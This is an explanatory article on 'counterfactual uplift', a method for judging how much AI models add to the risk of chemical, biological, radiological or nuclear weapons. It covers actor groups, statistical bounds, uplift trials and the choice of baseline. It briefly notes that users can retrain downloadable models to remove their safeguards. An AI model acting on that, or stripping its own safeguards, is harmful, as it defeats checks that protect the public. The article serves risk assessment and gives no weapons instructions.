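# Counterfactual uplift: how much a new tool adds to the risk that someone builds a weapon of mass destruction

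## Background: weapons, actors and what "uplift" means

Counterfactual uplift is the difference between what an actor achieves with a tool and what that actor would have achieved without it. Analysts use it to judge how much a new technology adds to the danger of weapons of mass destruction, which can kill very large numbers of people in a single attack. Most of the recent discussion concerns artificial intelligence (AI) models that can provide a good deal of biological knowledge, but the idea applies equally to a machine tool, a published paper or a hired expert.

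Assessing a tool's uplift means asking who can now do something they could not do before. An accurate answer from an AI model about a dangerous virus does not by itself show that the model is dangerous, because the same answer may be in a textbook and the person who asked may be unable to act on it. A high test score is not enough either. On the Virology Capabilities Test, a set of questions about laboratory troubleshooting, the leading model scored 43.8%, while virologists answering within their own specialities scored 22.1%. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares, 2026) reports those figures and adds that a benchmark score does not establish an ability to carry an experiment through from start to finish. In *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025), the AI developer Anthropic similarly says that evaluators need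 more than a quiz and have to compare a model's usefulness with that of the internet, the most easily accessible alternative.

People made this mistake before AI models could answer questions. In 2011 a US government advisory board on biosecurity wanted to edit an article on H5N1 bird flu before publication, and commentators feared that hostile readers would repeat the experiments. *Restricted Science*, a later analysis, calls such fears exaggerated, because scientific skill builds up over years of experimentation and is hard to pass on through published articles. The board had interviewed the lead authors and several influenza experts, but not the scientists and technicians who did the laboratory work. Important details about how hard that work had been came out only after the board had made its recommendation.

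### The weapons and the stages of an effort

Specialists call these weapons CBRN, which stands for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear. Chemical weapons are poisons. Biological weapons spread disease-causing organisms such as bacteria and viruses or, in some definitions, the toxins that organisms make. Radiological weapons scatter radioactive material without a nuclear explosion. Nuclear weapons can release more than a million times as much energy as the same weight of conventional explosive.

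The four kinds of weapon differ so much that the label "weapons of mass destruction" can mislead. The Office of Technology Assessment, a research office of the US Congress, questioned in *Proliferation of Weapons of Mass Destruction* (1993) whether chemical weapons belonged under that label, since an attacker needs far more material to produce comparable results. In a footnote, it described radiological weapons as closer in their effects to chemical weapons than to nuclear ones. Biological weapons could, in conditions that favour the attacker, kill as many people as nuclear weapons of comparable size. Nuclear weapons infrastructure was considerably harder and more expensive to build than the chemical or biological equivalent, unless a state could obtain the nuclear material ready-made.

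"Proliferation" usually means the spread of these weapons to more states. Acquisition by terrorists is a related problem, though terrorists have smaller budgets. In both cases, someone has to form the intent, gather knowledge and plans, obtain materials, produce the weapon, and deliver it. Failure at any stage can ruin the whole effort, so help with one stage changes the outcome only for an actor who would otherwise have failed at that stage and who can complete the others.

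The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo made the nerve agent sarin and released it on the Tokyo subway in 1995, killing 14 people. According to *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?*, an article in the AI news publication Transformer, the toll could have run to hundreds or more if the cult had worked out how to disperse the sarin. Most evaluations of AI and biology test the design and production stages. Jasper Götting of SecureBio, a non-profit that works on pandemic preparedness, told Transformer that the operational side of such attacks is less well understood.

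### The actors

Four types of actor recur in this literature: the lone individual, the small group, the well-funded organisation and the state. They differ in money, skills and how long they can keep trying. Chan and colleagues expect lone actors to gain mainly information and troubleshooting support from AI, while limited expertise and the physical work continue to hold them back. Organised groups can pool skills and equipment, which lets them put the same information to practical use. A state is already so capable that its relative gain may be small, but with specialist staff and advanced facilities, even a modest improvement could matter in absolute terms.

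An insider can belong to any of these types. A scientist who already works in a laboratory with dangerous organisms can get around the checks that stop an outsider, and safeguards built into an AI model do little to prevent this.

Actors also need to be classified by skill, since a lone individual may be a schoolboy or a professor. A "novice" usually means a person with little or no training in the relevant science, but developers and researchers draw the line in different places. When Anthropic tightened the safeguards on its Claude Opus 4 model in 2025, for instance, it was concerned with people who already had a basic background in science or engineering.

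A person or group also needs both ability and motive, and few have both. The United States alone awards nearly 10,000 doctorates in the biological and biomedical sciences every year, according to Transformer, yet biological attacks remain extremely rare. One worry is that AI could give people who already have the motive the skill they lack.

### Tacit knowledge

Much of the disagreement about AI and weapons is about how far written or spoken advice can replace practical experience. The sociologist Harry Collins encountered this problem in the early 1970s while studying laboratories that were trying to copy a new type of carbon dioxide laser. The journals contained very good information on how to build one, but as Collins recalled in Physics Today's *Q&A* (2021), nobody succeeded without having spent time in a laboratory where the laser already worked.

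Part of the trouble in building the laser was the length of the wire between a capacitor and an electrode. A circuit diagram shows the two connected, but a newcomer working from it naturally puts the heavy capacitor on the bench, which makes the wire too long for the laser to fire. Visitors to a successful laboratory had seen the metal frame that held the capacitor up near the electrode, so they built one too.

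Those visitors brought home tacit knowledge, a concept that the physical chemist Michael Polanyi introduced. Collins (2000), in *Tacit Knowledge, Trust, and the Q of Sapphire*, defines it as knowledge or abilities that scientists can pass on through personal contact but cannot, or do not yet, put into formulae, diagrams or instructions.

His main example there is a measurement of how slowly the vibrations of a sapphire crystal die away, a quantity called the quality factor. For about twenty years a team at Moscow State University had claimed values of up to 4 × 10⁸. Groups at Caltech, Stanford, Perth and Glasgow tried to match this, but until the summer of 1999 none of them got beyond about 5 × 10⁷. The Glasgow physicists spent a week in Moscow in 1998 and then hosted a Moscow colleague in their own laboratory for a week, without success. He came back the next summer, and after another week's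 work they measured a value above 10⁸. They had learned, in part, to be patient and vary the set-up by tiny amounts for days before believing a result. Another detail, according to an editorial in Nature, was that the thread holding the crystal worked better with a film of grease, which one of the Russians supplied by running the thread across the bridge of his nose.

Collins sorts tacit knowledge into five kinds. The first is knowledge that experts conceal or that journals have no room to print. The second is not passed on because expert and learner attend to different things, and the learner does not know what to ask. The third is easy to point at but hard to describe. The fourth consists of things the expert does without realising they matter. The fifth consists of things people can do without being able to say how, such as forming correct sentences in their native language.

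This breakdown matters for AI because the definition covers both knowledge that nobody has written down and knowledge that nobody can write down. A model trained on a vast number of protocols and online discussions could plausibly supply tricks that a particular article left out, or raise a point that a beginner would not have thought to ask about. It is harder to see how text could convey a habit that the expert has never noticed. The barrier can also weaken without AI. Collins observes that tacit knowledge becomes routine as scientists understand a procedure better and as somebody packages it into ready-to-use equipment.

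*Tacit knowledge as the unifying factor in evidence based medicine* notes that scientists in the laser study could not tell whether they had the necessary expertise until they tried to build the laser. Similarly, a novice who has read a convincing set of instructions presumably cannot tell whether they have the skill to follow them, and neither can an evaluator who grades the instructions without watching anyone try. How high the barrier is for biological weapons is still disputed. Anthropic suspects that it may be lower than many people have assumed, but bases this on a pilot with eight participants and fairly basic tasks.

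### Language models and biological design tools

"AI" in this debate covers two kinds of software. Large language models (LLMs), such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, are trained on huge amounts of text. They can explain, plan and advise, and answer follow-up questions when something goes wrong. Biological design tools are trained on biological data such as protein structures or DNA sequences. They predict how a molecule will fold or behave, and some propose new molecules or sequences. According to Chan and colleagues, researchers have used two such models, Evo and Evo 2, to generate complete genomes for viruses that infect bacteria, and 16 of the resulting viruses were viable. Chan and colleagues know of no published study that used AI to design a new human pathogen from end to end and confirmed the result by experiment.

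Design tools have mostly required a trained user. A reporter for Transformer, who has a doctorate in neuroscience, looked up a half-remembered protein in the public database of AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's structure predictor, and could make little sense of the results. A chatbot could explain the terms, but using the information would still have taken expertise the reporter lacked. This suggests that language models help people with little training the most, while design tools extend what trained people can attempt.

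The division between language models and specialised biological tools is becoming less clear. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in the second *International AI Safety Report*, a review that more than 100 experts helped to produce, describe AI agents that run biological software for users who give instructions in ordinary language. They consider it unclear how much this changes the overall risk, particularly for novices compared with people who already have expertise. The two kinds of software also differ in who controls them. Most people use the leading language models through a company that can refuse a request, whereas anyone can download most biological tools. One survey that Bengio and colleagues cite found that only 3% of 375 biological tools had any safeguards.

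### How "uplift" entered the debate

Officials were asking what an actor could do without help long before the term "uplift" was used. A 1993 study by the Office of Technology Assessment compared the hurdles facing nuclear, biological and chemical programmes, from raw materials and trained staff to the cost of a plant and the engineering of a usable weapon. It judged export controls by considering what a country could do without outside help. Controls would be worthwhile at "chokepoints", steps that would be slow or difficult without that help, but would fail wherever the country could make the item itself, buy it from an uncontrolled supplier or find a substitute.

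The same study distinguished capability from threat. It argued that technical capability was necessary for a weapons programme but was not sufficient and did not cause one. Counting all the states able to start a programme would considerably overstate the danger, while counting only the states that admitted to one would understate it. The study also described how expertise crosses borders when a government hires foreign specialists or sends its own scientists to study abroad, and it warned that this movement is hard to police because "brains are multiuse instruments". An AI model that tutors its user is more like the hired specialist than an exported machine.

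Two decades later, the argument had moved to biology. Because of cheap DNA synthesis, open genome databases and amateur laboratories, many policymakers believed that biology was undergoing "de-skilling" and that people outside professional laboratories would soon be able to misuse it. *Synthetic Biology and Biosecurity*, published in 2014, challenged that account and identified five "myths" in the discussion around it.

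Language models reopened the question in 2023. In a classroom exercise at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, chatbots took under an hour to name candidate pandemic pathogens and suggest ways of acquiring them. The exercise drew wide attention, but it did not show what the same students could have found with a search engine. In the same year, a White House executive order called for evaluations of whether AI could lower the barriers to CBRN weapons. The research organisation RAND and the AI developer OpenAI then compared people who had only internet access with people who also had a language model. Such experiments became known as uplift trials.

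AI developers wrote the word "uplift" into their safety policies. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) examines one policy that sets its critical threshold at "material uplift (beyond other publicly available research or tools)" that would enable a non-expert to reliably produce and deploy a CBRN weapon. The paper criticizes the developer for never specifying how much uplift counts as material. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) uses nearly the same comparison, defining material uplift as the increase in an adversary's capability over what other public research or tools would allow.

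Researchers still use "uplift" loosely. Chan and colleagues define capability uplift as the ability of AI systems to perform complex research tasks faster and with less human expertise. This definition omits the comparison with what a person could do anyway, which is needed to avoid the original mistake. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) distinguishes "real uplift", seen in laboratory work, from knowledge-based uplift, seen in written plans. Developers also do not always compare a model with the internet. For the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), the developer Reflection tested whether its model helped novices more than a rival's model, Kimi K3, to find out what releasing one more model would add.

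Bengio and colleagues describe the evidence for real-world uplift, as of early 2026, as mixed. Earlier studies found small effects or none, while a more recent one found that models without safeguards helped substantially with tasks that stand in for acquiring a biological weapon. They caution that the earlier studies used small, possibly unrepresentative samples and quickly became outdated as models improved, and that the newer findings need confirmation from larger studies.

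## The four groups of actors, and why one of them matters most

If an attempt can only succeed or fail, the people who would try to build a particular weapon fall into four groups, depending on whether they would succeed with the tool and whether they would succeed with only the baseline, meaning everything else they could draw on. Already capable actors succeed either way. Enabled actors succeed only with the tool. Misled actors succeed only without it, perhaps because they trusted its confident wrong answer over a textbook, or lost months to that answer. Everyone else fails either way.

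Which group a person belongs to depends on the weapon, the tool, the baseline, the budget and the deadline. A chemist may be already capable of making a poison but unable to make a virus, no matter what help is available. Someone who could finish a task in two years alone, or in six months with a tool, is enabled if the deadline is one year and already capable if it is three.

### The same groups in medicine and marketing

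Statisticians have worked with groups like these for decades. In the potential-outcomes model, each person has one outcome if exposed to something and another if not, and the effect on that person is the difference between the two. *Identifiability, exchangeability and confounding revisited* (Greenland and Robins, 2009) traces the formal version to the statistician Jerzy Neyman in 1923. It also describes the main difficulty, which is that a researcher can observe at most one of the two outcomes. A student who completes a laboratory task with a chatbot's help has not shown that they would have failed without it. Having the same student repeat the task alone would not show this either, because they would have learned from the first attempt.

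In 1986 Greenland and Robins sorted people by how they would respond to a possible cause of disease. *Redundant causation from a sufficient cause perspective* lists their four types: "doomed" people, who fall ill whether or not they are exposed; "immune" people, who stay well in both cases; "susceptible-causative" people, who fall ill only if exposed; and "susceptible-preventive" people, who fall ill only if not exposed. The four groups of actors are the same types, with access to the tool as the exposure and building the weapon in place of falling ill.

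Clinical researchers use a similar scheme when patients do not take the treatment they were assigned in a trial. *Connecting Instrumental Variable methods for causal inference to the Estimand Framework* (2020) defines always-takers, who take the drug whatever their assignment, and never-takers, who never take it. Compliers take the drug only if they are assigned to it, and defiers take it only if they are not. Such groups are called "principal strata", from a framework that Constantine Frangakis and Donald Rubin published in 2002.

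Strata can also describe a result, such as survival. *Estimating the palliative effect of percutaneous endoscopic gastrostomy in an observational registry* divides patients by whether they would survive with a feeding tube and whether they would survive without one. This makes it possible to define the tube's effect among patients who would survive either way. This is the closest parallel to weapons, where success at building the weapon corresponds to survival and the harm that follows corresponds to the patient's later condition.

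Marketing has its own version of the four groups, and "uplift" is a standard term there. *Adapting Neural Networks for Uplift Models* (2020) cites work on uplift models going back to 1999. A "sure thing" buys the product whether or not the company calls, a "lost cause" never buys, a "persuadable" buys only if the company calls, and a "do-not-disturb" buys only if it doesn't. *Data-Driven Prescriptive Analytics Applications* (2024) points out that a discount for a sure thing is in a sense wasted, since the customer would have bought anyway. A company that credits a campaign with every sale that follows it is counting its sure things too, which is much the same mistake as counting every dangerous answer a chatbot gives as added danger.

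| Actor | With the tool | Without it | Epidemiology | Clinical trials | Marketing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Already capable | succeeds | succeeds | doomed | always-taker | sure thing |
| Enabled | succeeds | fails | causative | complier | persuadable |
| Misled | fails | succeeds | preventive | defier | do-not-disturb |
| Fails either way | fails | fails | immune | never-taker | lost cause |

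### The argument, premise by premise

The case for concentrating on enabled actors has three premises and a conclusion.

1. The danger that a tool adds is the expected harm in a world with the tool minus the expected harm in the baseline world.
2. Already capable actors do the same harm in both worlds.
3. Actors who fail either way do no harm in either world.
4. So the added danger is the harm that enabled actors do, less the harm that misled actors would have done without the tool.

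Let *N* be the number of people who would try, and let *a*, *e*, *m* and *n* be the shares who are already capable, enabled, misled and failing either way. Suppose for simplicity that each success does the same harm, *h*. Expected harm is *N*(*a* + *e*)*h* with the tool and *N*(*a* + *m*)*h* without it. The marginal risk is the difference, *N*(*e* − *m*)*h*, because *a* cancels out.

Premise 1 is nearly a definition, but people who accept it can still disagree about what belongs in the baseline world. The next section covers that choice.

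Premises 2 and 3 have a counterpart in the analysis of clinical trials. The exclusion restriction is the assumption that a patient's assignment can affect their health only by changing whether they take the drug. *Estimating the Complier Average Causal Effect in Randomised Controlled Trials with Non-Compliance* (2025) explains that under this assumption the effect is zero for always-takers and never-takers, since they receive the same treatment whatever their assignment. For weapons, the equivalent assumption is that a tool can affect harm only by changing whether an actor succeeds.

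This claim is stronger than it may look. The purpose of the feeding-tube study was to find out whether the tube helped patients who would have lived without it. Likewise, a tool could help an actor who would have built a weapon anyway to build a more destructive one, or to build it sooner. Most of the dispute about the argument is over premise 2. A later section weighs the objections.

Premise 3 also has a weakness, because an attempt can fall far short of its aim and still kill people. Aum Shinrikyo's sarin attack did, but an analyst who defined success as hundreds of deaths would have to class the cult among the actors who fail. The analyst could lower that threshold, or stop sorting actors into those who succeed and those who fail and instead estimate the harm each would do with and without the tool. The later section on expected deaths covers the second approach.

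Sorting people into four groups also assumes that each person's outcome is fixed in advance, but luck plays a part in any long technical project. Greenland and Robins note that this assumption isn't essential, because each fixed outcome can be replaced by a probability. An actor might have a 5% chance of success without the tool and a 20% chance with it. That person belongs to none of the four groups, but the tool's effect on them adds 0.15 to the expected number of successes. Adding up these changes over everyone gives the same difference between the worlds as before. The danger still comes from people whose chances the tool changes, and these may include some whom an analyst would loosely describe as already capable.

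### Ten thousand people who would try

Suppose 10,000 people try to build some weapon. Ten would succeed with or without the tool, 30 would succeed only with it, 2 would succeed only without it because it would mislead them, and the other 9,958 would fail either way. That makes 12 successes without the tool (10 + 2) and 40 with it (10 + 30). The tool adds a net 28 successes, and the increase comes entirely from the 30 people it enables, who are 0.3% of the total.

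Suppose researchers try to measure this by recruiting only from the ten who are already capable, perhaps because they think experts are the serious threat. Everyone succeeds with or without the tool, so the measured uplift is zero. If they recruit only from the 9,958, nobody succeeds in either condition, and the measured uplift is again zero. Both results would be correct for the people in the study but would miss all 28 extra weapons.

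A random sample solves the problem only if it is very large. If researchers drew 100 people at random from the 10,000 and gave the tool to half of them, they could expect 0.2 successes among the 50 with the tool and 0.06 among the 50 without it. About three times in four, nobody in either half would succeed. This is one reason experimenters set tasks much easier than building a weapon, so that some participants succeed and some fail. But an easier task also changes who belongs to which group. People who would need help to build a weapon may manage the easier task alone, and people who can complete the easier task only with the tool may be unable to build a weapon even with help.

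### Why the average effect does not reveal the enabled group

A well-run uplift trial measures the success rate with the tool, *p*₁, and the success rate without it, *p*₀. The average effect is *p*₁ − *p*₀. In the example, *p*₁ is 0.40% and *p*₀ is 0.12%, so the average effect is 0.28 percentage points, or 28 people in 10,000. But the number of enabled actors is 30, and no trial could have shown that directly.

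Each observed result mixes two groups. People who have the tool and succeed are either enabled or already capable. People who lack it and fail are either enabled or would have failed with it too. *Sharp sensitivity bounds and maximin policy learning under violations of principal ignorability* (2026) describes the same mixing in trials with non-compliance, where researchers see what a patient did under one assignment but not what the patient would have done under the other.

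Still, the two rates do limit how large the enabled group can be. In the notation above,

*p*₁ = *a* + *e*  and  *p*₀ = *a* + *m*.

Subtracting gives *e* = (*p*₁ − *p*₀) + *m*. Since *m* cannot be negative, *e* is at least *p*₁ − *p*₀, and since *e* cannot be negative either, it is at least zero. For the upper limit, all enabled actors succeed with the tool, so *e* is no larger than *p*₁. They also all fail without it, so *e* is no larger than 1 − *p*₀. Together:

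max(0, *p*₁ − *p*₀) ≤ *e* ≤ min(*p*₁, 1 − *p*₀).

These limits come from the computer scientists Tian and Pearl (2000), in *Probabilities of Causation*, who call *e* the "probability of necessity and sufficiency", because for an enabled actor the tool is both needed and enough. They prove that the limits are sharp, meaning that nobody can narrow them without further data or assumptions. In the example the enabled number between 28 and 40, and the true figure of 30 is near the bottom of that range. Three quite different populations would produce exactly the same 12 and 40 successes:

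| Population of 10,000 | Already capable | Enabled | Misled | Fail either way |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody misled | 12 | 28 | 0 | 9,960 |
| The example | 10 | 30 | 2 | 9,958 |
| Nobody already capable | 0 | 40 | 12 | 9,948 |

The range can be much wider than this. If half of the participants succeed in each condition, the average effect is zero, but the enabled share could be anything from zero to 50%. At 50%, half of the participants would succeed only with the tool and the other half only without it.

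The range is narrow when success is rare, which helps in studying catastrophic weapons. As long as the tool helps on average and *p*₁ and *p*₀ add up to less than one, the gap between the limits equals *p*₀, the success rate without the tool. If almost nobody could build the weapon unaided, then almost nobody would succeed without the tool but fail with it, so the average effect is very close to the enabled share. The range is wider in trials that use easier tasks, where many people succeed without help. The limits also assume that *p*₁ and *p*₀ are known exactly, but a real trial only estimates them, so sampling error adds further uncertainty.

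If we **assume that nobody is misled**, *m* is zero and the enabled share is exactly *p*₁ − *p*₀. Tian and Pearl call this assumption monotonicity, and epidemiologists know it as "no prevention". It would be safe for a tool that people could freely use or ignore without harming their chances. It is less safe for a tool that gives advice with mistakes a beginner cannot spot. Even the AI model that outscored virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test got more than half of the questions wrong, so a novice who relied on it could well be misled. A trial in which people with the tool did clearly worse would refute monotonicity, but one in which they did better would not confirm it, because the enabled participants could simply outnumber the misled ones. Tian and Pearl offer a further check that combines experiments with records of what people did outside them, but there are too few real attempts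 to build weapons of mass destruction to supply such records.

Researchers can sometimes narrow the range without new assumptions by splitting the population into groups. The biostatistician Cai (2012), in *Stratified Analysis of 'Probabilities of Causation'*, calculates the limits separately for people with different characteristics and then combines them. Suppose that 100 of the 10,000 have relevant training, including all 10 already capable actors and both misled ones. Of these 100, 12 succeed without the tool and 10 with it, so between 0 and 10 of them are enabled. Among the untrained 9,900, nobody succeeds without the tool and 30 succeed with it, so exactly 30 are enabled. The combined range is now 30 to 40 instead of 28 to 40, because the split shows that the tool lowers the trained group's success rate. Partial knowledge of what causes what can also narrow the range, according to *Bounding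 Probabilities of Causation with Partial Causal Diagrams* (2026).

Some statisticians doubt that such groups are worth estimating. *Causal inference with recurrent and competing events* argues that a principal stratum is an unknown and possibly very small subset of the population, so its use in decisions is unclear. This objection has some merit for weapons. If every success does equal harm, the marginal risk depends on *e* − *m*, which a trial measures directly, so there is no need to estimate *e* separately.

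But successes are unlikely to be equally harmful. Suppose that each of the 30 enabled actors would kill 10 people, while each of the 2 misled actors, who had the skill to succeed unaided, would have killed 500. The tool then causes 300 deaths and prevents 1,000, even though it adds 28 successes. If the casualty figures are swapped, it causes 15,000 deaths and prevents 20. The average effect is 0.28 percentage points in both cases.

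### Ratios and differences

Researchers often report uplift as a ratio. For example, *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) reports that novices with language models were 4.16 times as accurate as novices without them. Rises from 5% to about 21% and from 20% to about 83% both give this ratio, so the ratio alone doesn't show how many more people would succeed at a task.

A tool that multiplies a group's success rate by five, from 0.01% to 0.05%, would add 0.04 percentage points, or 4 successes among 10,000 people. A tool that multiplies the rate by only 1.2, from 20% to 24%, would add 4 percentage points, or 400 successes among 10,000 people, which is a hundred times as many.

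Doctors face the same choice between relative and absolute scales. Colnet, Josse and colleagues (2023), in *Risk ratio, odds ratio, risk difference*, use the example of a blood-pressure treatment that cuts the risk of stroke by 40% in two groups of patients. It prevents 6 strokes per 1,000 patients at mild risk and 80 per 1,000 at moderate risk, so a doctor would have to treat 167 mild-risk patients to prevent one stroke, but only 13 moderate-risk patients. Colnet and colleagues cite experiments in which the choice of scale changed how willing physicians were to treat, and note that newspapers mostly report the relative figure, which sounds more dramatic.

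Marginal risk is the difference a tool makes to the probability of success, and it has to be multiplied by the size of the group to give the number of added successes. If the first tool had a million users and the second had 100, the first, with its fivefold increase, would add 400 successes, and the second, with its 1.2-fold increase, would add 4. A small increase in the chance of success among many novices can therefore add more risk than a large increase among a few experts.

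The ratio is useful after an attack, for estimating how likely it is that someone who had the tool and succeeded would have failed without it. Tian and Pearl show that this probability is at least 1 − *p*₀/*p*₁, provided that people with the tool are otherwise comparable to people without it. In the example of 10,000 people, this gives at least 70%, and the true figure is 30 out of 40, or 75%. The minimum is 80% for the fivefold tool and 17% for the 1.2-fold tool. Courts have often taken a ratio above 2 as a criterion for legal responsibility, because it makes the exposure more likely than not to have been necessary for the injury. A tool can therefore be necessary for most of the successful attacks by people who use it and still add very few attacks.

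### Who belongs in the population

Every rate in this argument applies to people who would try to build a weapon, a far smaller group than the users of a product. If the 10,000 were scattered among 100 million chatbot users, the same 28 extra successes would come to 0.000028% of users. A company could truthfully report that its model had almost no effect on the average user's chance of building a weapon, even though the number of extra weapons would be the same.

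Including people who would never try to build a weapon can also make a tool look more dangerous than it is. Many professional biologists might be able to do something dangerous with a good AI model that they could not do without it. A test of ability counts them as enabled, but they add nothing to the danger if none of them wants to do it. Trials measure what volunteers can do, not whether they ever would, so researchers need other evidence about intent.

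A tool may also change who tries. Someone who would have given up on the idea might go ahead after a chatbot makes the project look feasible. The definition covers such people if the population consists of everyone who would try in at least one of the two worlds. Those who try and succeed only because the tool exists then count as enabled, and those who try because of the tool but fail belong to the group that fails either way. An analyst who counts only people who would try in the baseline world would leave out both.

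Volunteers rarely have the same mix of skills as the people who would try to build a weapon, but differences in success rates are easier to adjust for this than ratios. Colnet and colleagues show that the difference for a whole population is the average of the differences in its subgroups, weighted by their size. Suppose half of a trial's participants are complete beginners, whom the tool does not help, and half are biology graduates, whose success rate it raises by 10 percentage points. The trial's average effect is 5 points. If nine in ten would-be attackers are beginners and the rest are graduates, the average effect among would-be attackers is 1 point. The adjustment works only if a beginner or graduate with hostile intent gains as much from the tool as a volunteer with the same background. That may not hold, because a volunteer working for a few weeks under supervision may behave quite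 differently from somebody committed to an attack.

### A proposed test, and what it would mean if everybody passed

Righetti (2024), in *Dangerous capability tests should be harder*, argues that most tests of dangerous knowledge are informative only when an AI model fails. A model that fails is probably safe, but if it passes, sceptics can object that the test was too easy to prove anything. He therefore proposes a "gold standard": a large randomised trial in which people with no expertise try to make a relatively harmless virus from start to finish. Half would have AI mentors and half would have only the internet. Each participant would get $50,000, access to a secure laboratory equipped like a garage lab, and perhaps three months. They would have to find and adapt the method, buy the equipment and learn the practical skills on their own, and would win a large cash prize if they succeeded.

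Righetti allows for changes to make the test safer, such as having an expert watch and step in if needed, or having a trained team carry out the most sensitive steps. He admits that people would argue about who counts as a non-expert, and about whether drastic action would require a success rate of 5% or 50%. The trial closest to his test so far, by the research group Active Site, gave 153 novices eight weeks of laboratory tasks. One of the people who ran it, writing for the AI evaluation organisation METR (2026), says the trial tested whether a novice could use AI to perform tasks "they could not otherwise perform", which is a question about the enabled group. Its results come later, with those of the other trials.

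One reader of the proposal thought complete beginners were the wrong people to worry about. The reader called basic laboratory skills "a very thin line of defense", since a great many people have spent a month in a laboratory and some of them could teach a layperson under a pretext. If that is right, a trial limited to people with no laboratory experience might place nearly everyone in the group that fails with or without the tool, and miss an enabled group with slightly more experience.

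Another question was what to conclude if both halves of the trial had high success rates. Righetti replied that this "seems bad", but would also mean that the AI was "not counterfactual" (the danger would be high with or without it), so adding safeguards to models was probably not the way to reduce the risk.

The strength of this inference depends on the success rate. If 95% of each half succeeded, at most 5% of participants could be enabled, and Righetti's conclusion would be fairly safe. If 50% of each half succeeded, the AI might still be enabling many participants while causing equally many others to fail. The inference also depends on which tools the internet group could use. If they could use another company's chatbot, equal success rates would show only that the model under test added little beyond what its rivals offer, and AI models taken together might still be adding a great deal.

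## What the actor would have had without the tool

A tool's uplift can't be calculated until someone specifies the baseline. In the example of 10,000 people who would try to build a weapon, 12 succeed without the tool and 40 with it, but the 12 depends on what other resources those people have. The table gives invented figures for several sets of other resources, assuming that the tool is a new AI model and that people keep those resources when they get it.

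| What people can already use | Succeed without the new model | Succeed with it | Successes it adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Textbooks | 5 | 36 | 31 |
| Textbooks and internet search | 12 | 40 | 28 |
| Textbooks, search and a willing specialist | 45 | 60 | 15 |
| Textbooks, search and a freely downloadable model | 28 | 40 | 12 |
| Textbooks, search and the developer's model from last year | 32 | 40 | 8 |
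| Textbooks, search and a rival's current model | 38 | 41 | 3 |

Depending on the base case, the table shows the model adding 28 successes or 3, so a critic could report the first figure and the developer the second, and both would be right. The 28 is relevant to whether models this capable need safeguards at all, and the 3 to whether it would help if this one company withheld its model. Raman, Madkour and colleagues (2025), in *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence*, advise developers to use comparisons with appropriate base cases to tell "minimal" from "substantial" increases in risk.

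### Choosing a baseline

Uplift trials usually use internet search as the baseline, including the one in OpenAI's *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation*. Anthropic points out that much of the information online is contradictory or misleading, and that a website cannot help in real time when someone gets stuck.

The baseline of web search without AI is disappearing. People who wanted instructions for weapons once had to find printed pamphlets and later searched online, and Anthropic expects them to ask AI models next. Search engines now put AI-written answers above their links, so people who search the web without seeing a language model's output are becoming hard to find outside trials, where researchers can block access to AI.

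Human help is harder to include in the baseline. A study whose participants work alone measures what a tool adds for a loner, which may be much more than it adds for a group that includes a biologist. But a would-be attacker who consults a specialist has to reveal something about the project, and the specialist may refuse or call the police. The baseline should therefore include only the help this actor would in fact have obtained and used.

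The same rule applies to other AI models. A developer's model from last year belongs in the baseline only if people can still use it. A rival's model counts only for the help an attacker can get from it, which may be far less than the model could give. GPT-Rosalind-6, OpenAI's biology model for approved organisations, has the same weights (the learned numbers that determine how a model behaves) as the company's general model, GPT-6 Astra. The two differ only in what they will answer and who can use them. Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó una IA para biología que responde más consultas de riesgo* (2026) reports that, on a test of knowledge relevant to biological risk, Astra refused 29.2% of the questions and got 63.3% right, while GPT-Rosalind-6 refused 9.4% and got 78.3% right. These are OpenAI's own results, but they show how much refusals alone can change what a user gets.

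Refusals protect much less when anyone can download a model's weights. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) explains that users can retrain such a model to remove its safeguards and run it on their own machines, where the developer cannot see what they do. A company can withdraw or patch a model that it hosts itself, but it cannot recall downloaded copies, so a model with downloadable weights becomes a permanent part of the baseline.

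Whatever the baseline, both sides of the comparison should be tested under the same conditions. In October 2026 OpenAI lowered Astra's published score on a biology test run by SecureBio from 61.6% to 59.2%. Infobae reports that Astra had access to web search when it got the original score, while the models listed for comparison did not. Part of Astra's apparent lead therefore came from web search. The correction was small, but the same mistake in an uplift trial could cause help that users got from the web to be counted as help from the model.

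### A framework for marginal risk

Kapoor and colleagues proposed a procedure for making such comparisons explicit. They developed it for open foundation models, meaning large general-purpose AI models whose weights are widely available, but it would work for other tools. It has six steps:

1. **Identify the threat.** The analyst names the misuse, describes how someone would carry it out, and says who that person is and what resources they have. A lone hacker and a state agency will use different methods.
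2. **Describe the existing risk.** This is the harm that people could do, or already do, without open models.
3. **Describe the existing defences.** These may be technical, such as spam filters, or legal, such as a ban on distributing certain material.
4. **Look for evidence of marginal risk.** The analyst asks what open models add to the risk in step 2, given the defences in step 3. If a model repeats what is on Wikipedia, it adds little.
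5. **Judge how easily society could defend against the new risk.** Defenders can adapt, sometimes with the help of the same models.
6. **State the uncertainties and assumptions.** For example, a conclusion may depend on how quickly models improve or how cheap they become to run.

Step 2 gives most of the baseline world, and step 4 gives the difference between that world and the one with the tool. Step 5 accounts for how governments and companies may respond to a new danger, which an uplift trial cannot measure because it holds everything else constant. Because of these responses, the marginal risk may be smaller a year after a release than on the day of the release.

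The same procedure can show that a tool adds little risk or that it adds a meaningful amount. Kapoor and colleagues apply it to software that finds security flaws automatically, and judge the marginal risk from open models to be low as of early 2024. Attackers already had such software, defenders could use it too, and there was no known case of a malicious user succeeding with an open model. They reach the opposite conclusion about sexual images of real people made without their consent. Photoshop had long made such images possible, but open models let people who can't use Photoshop produce them, and can be adapted to depict a specific person. Many of these models run on a phone or laptop, so it is infeasible to stop the models from spreading.

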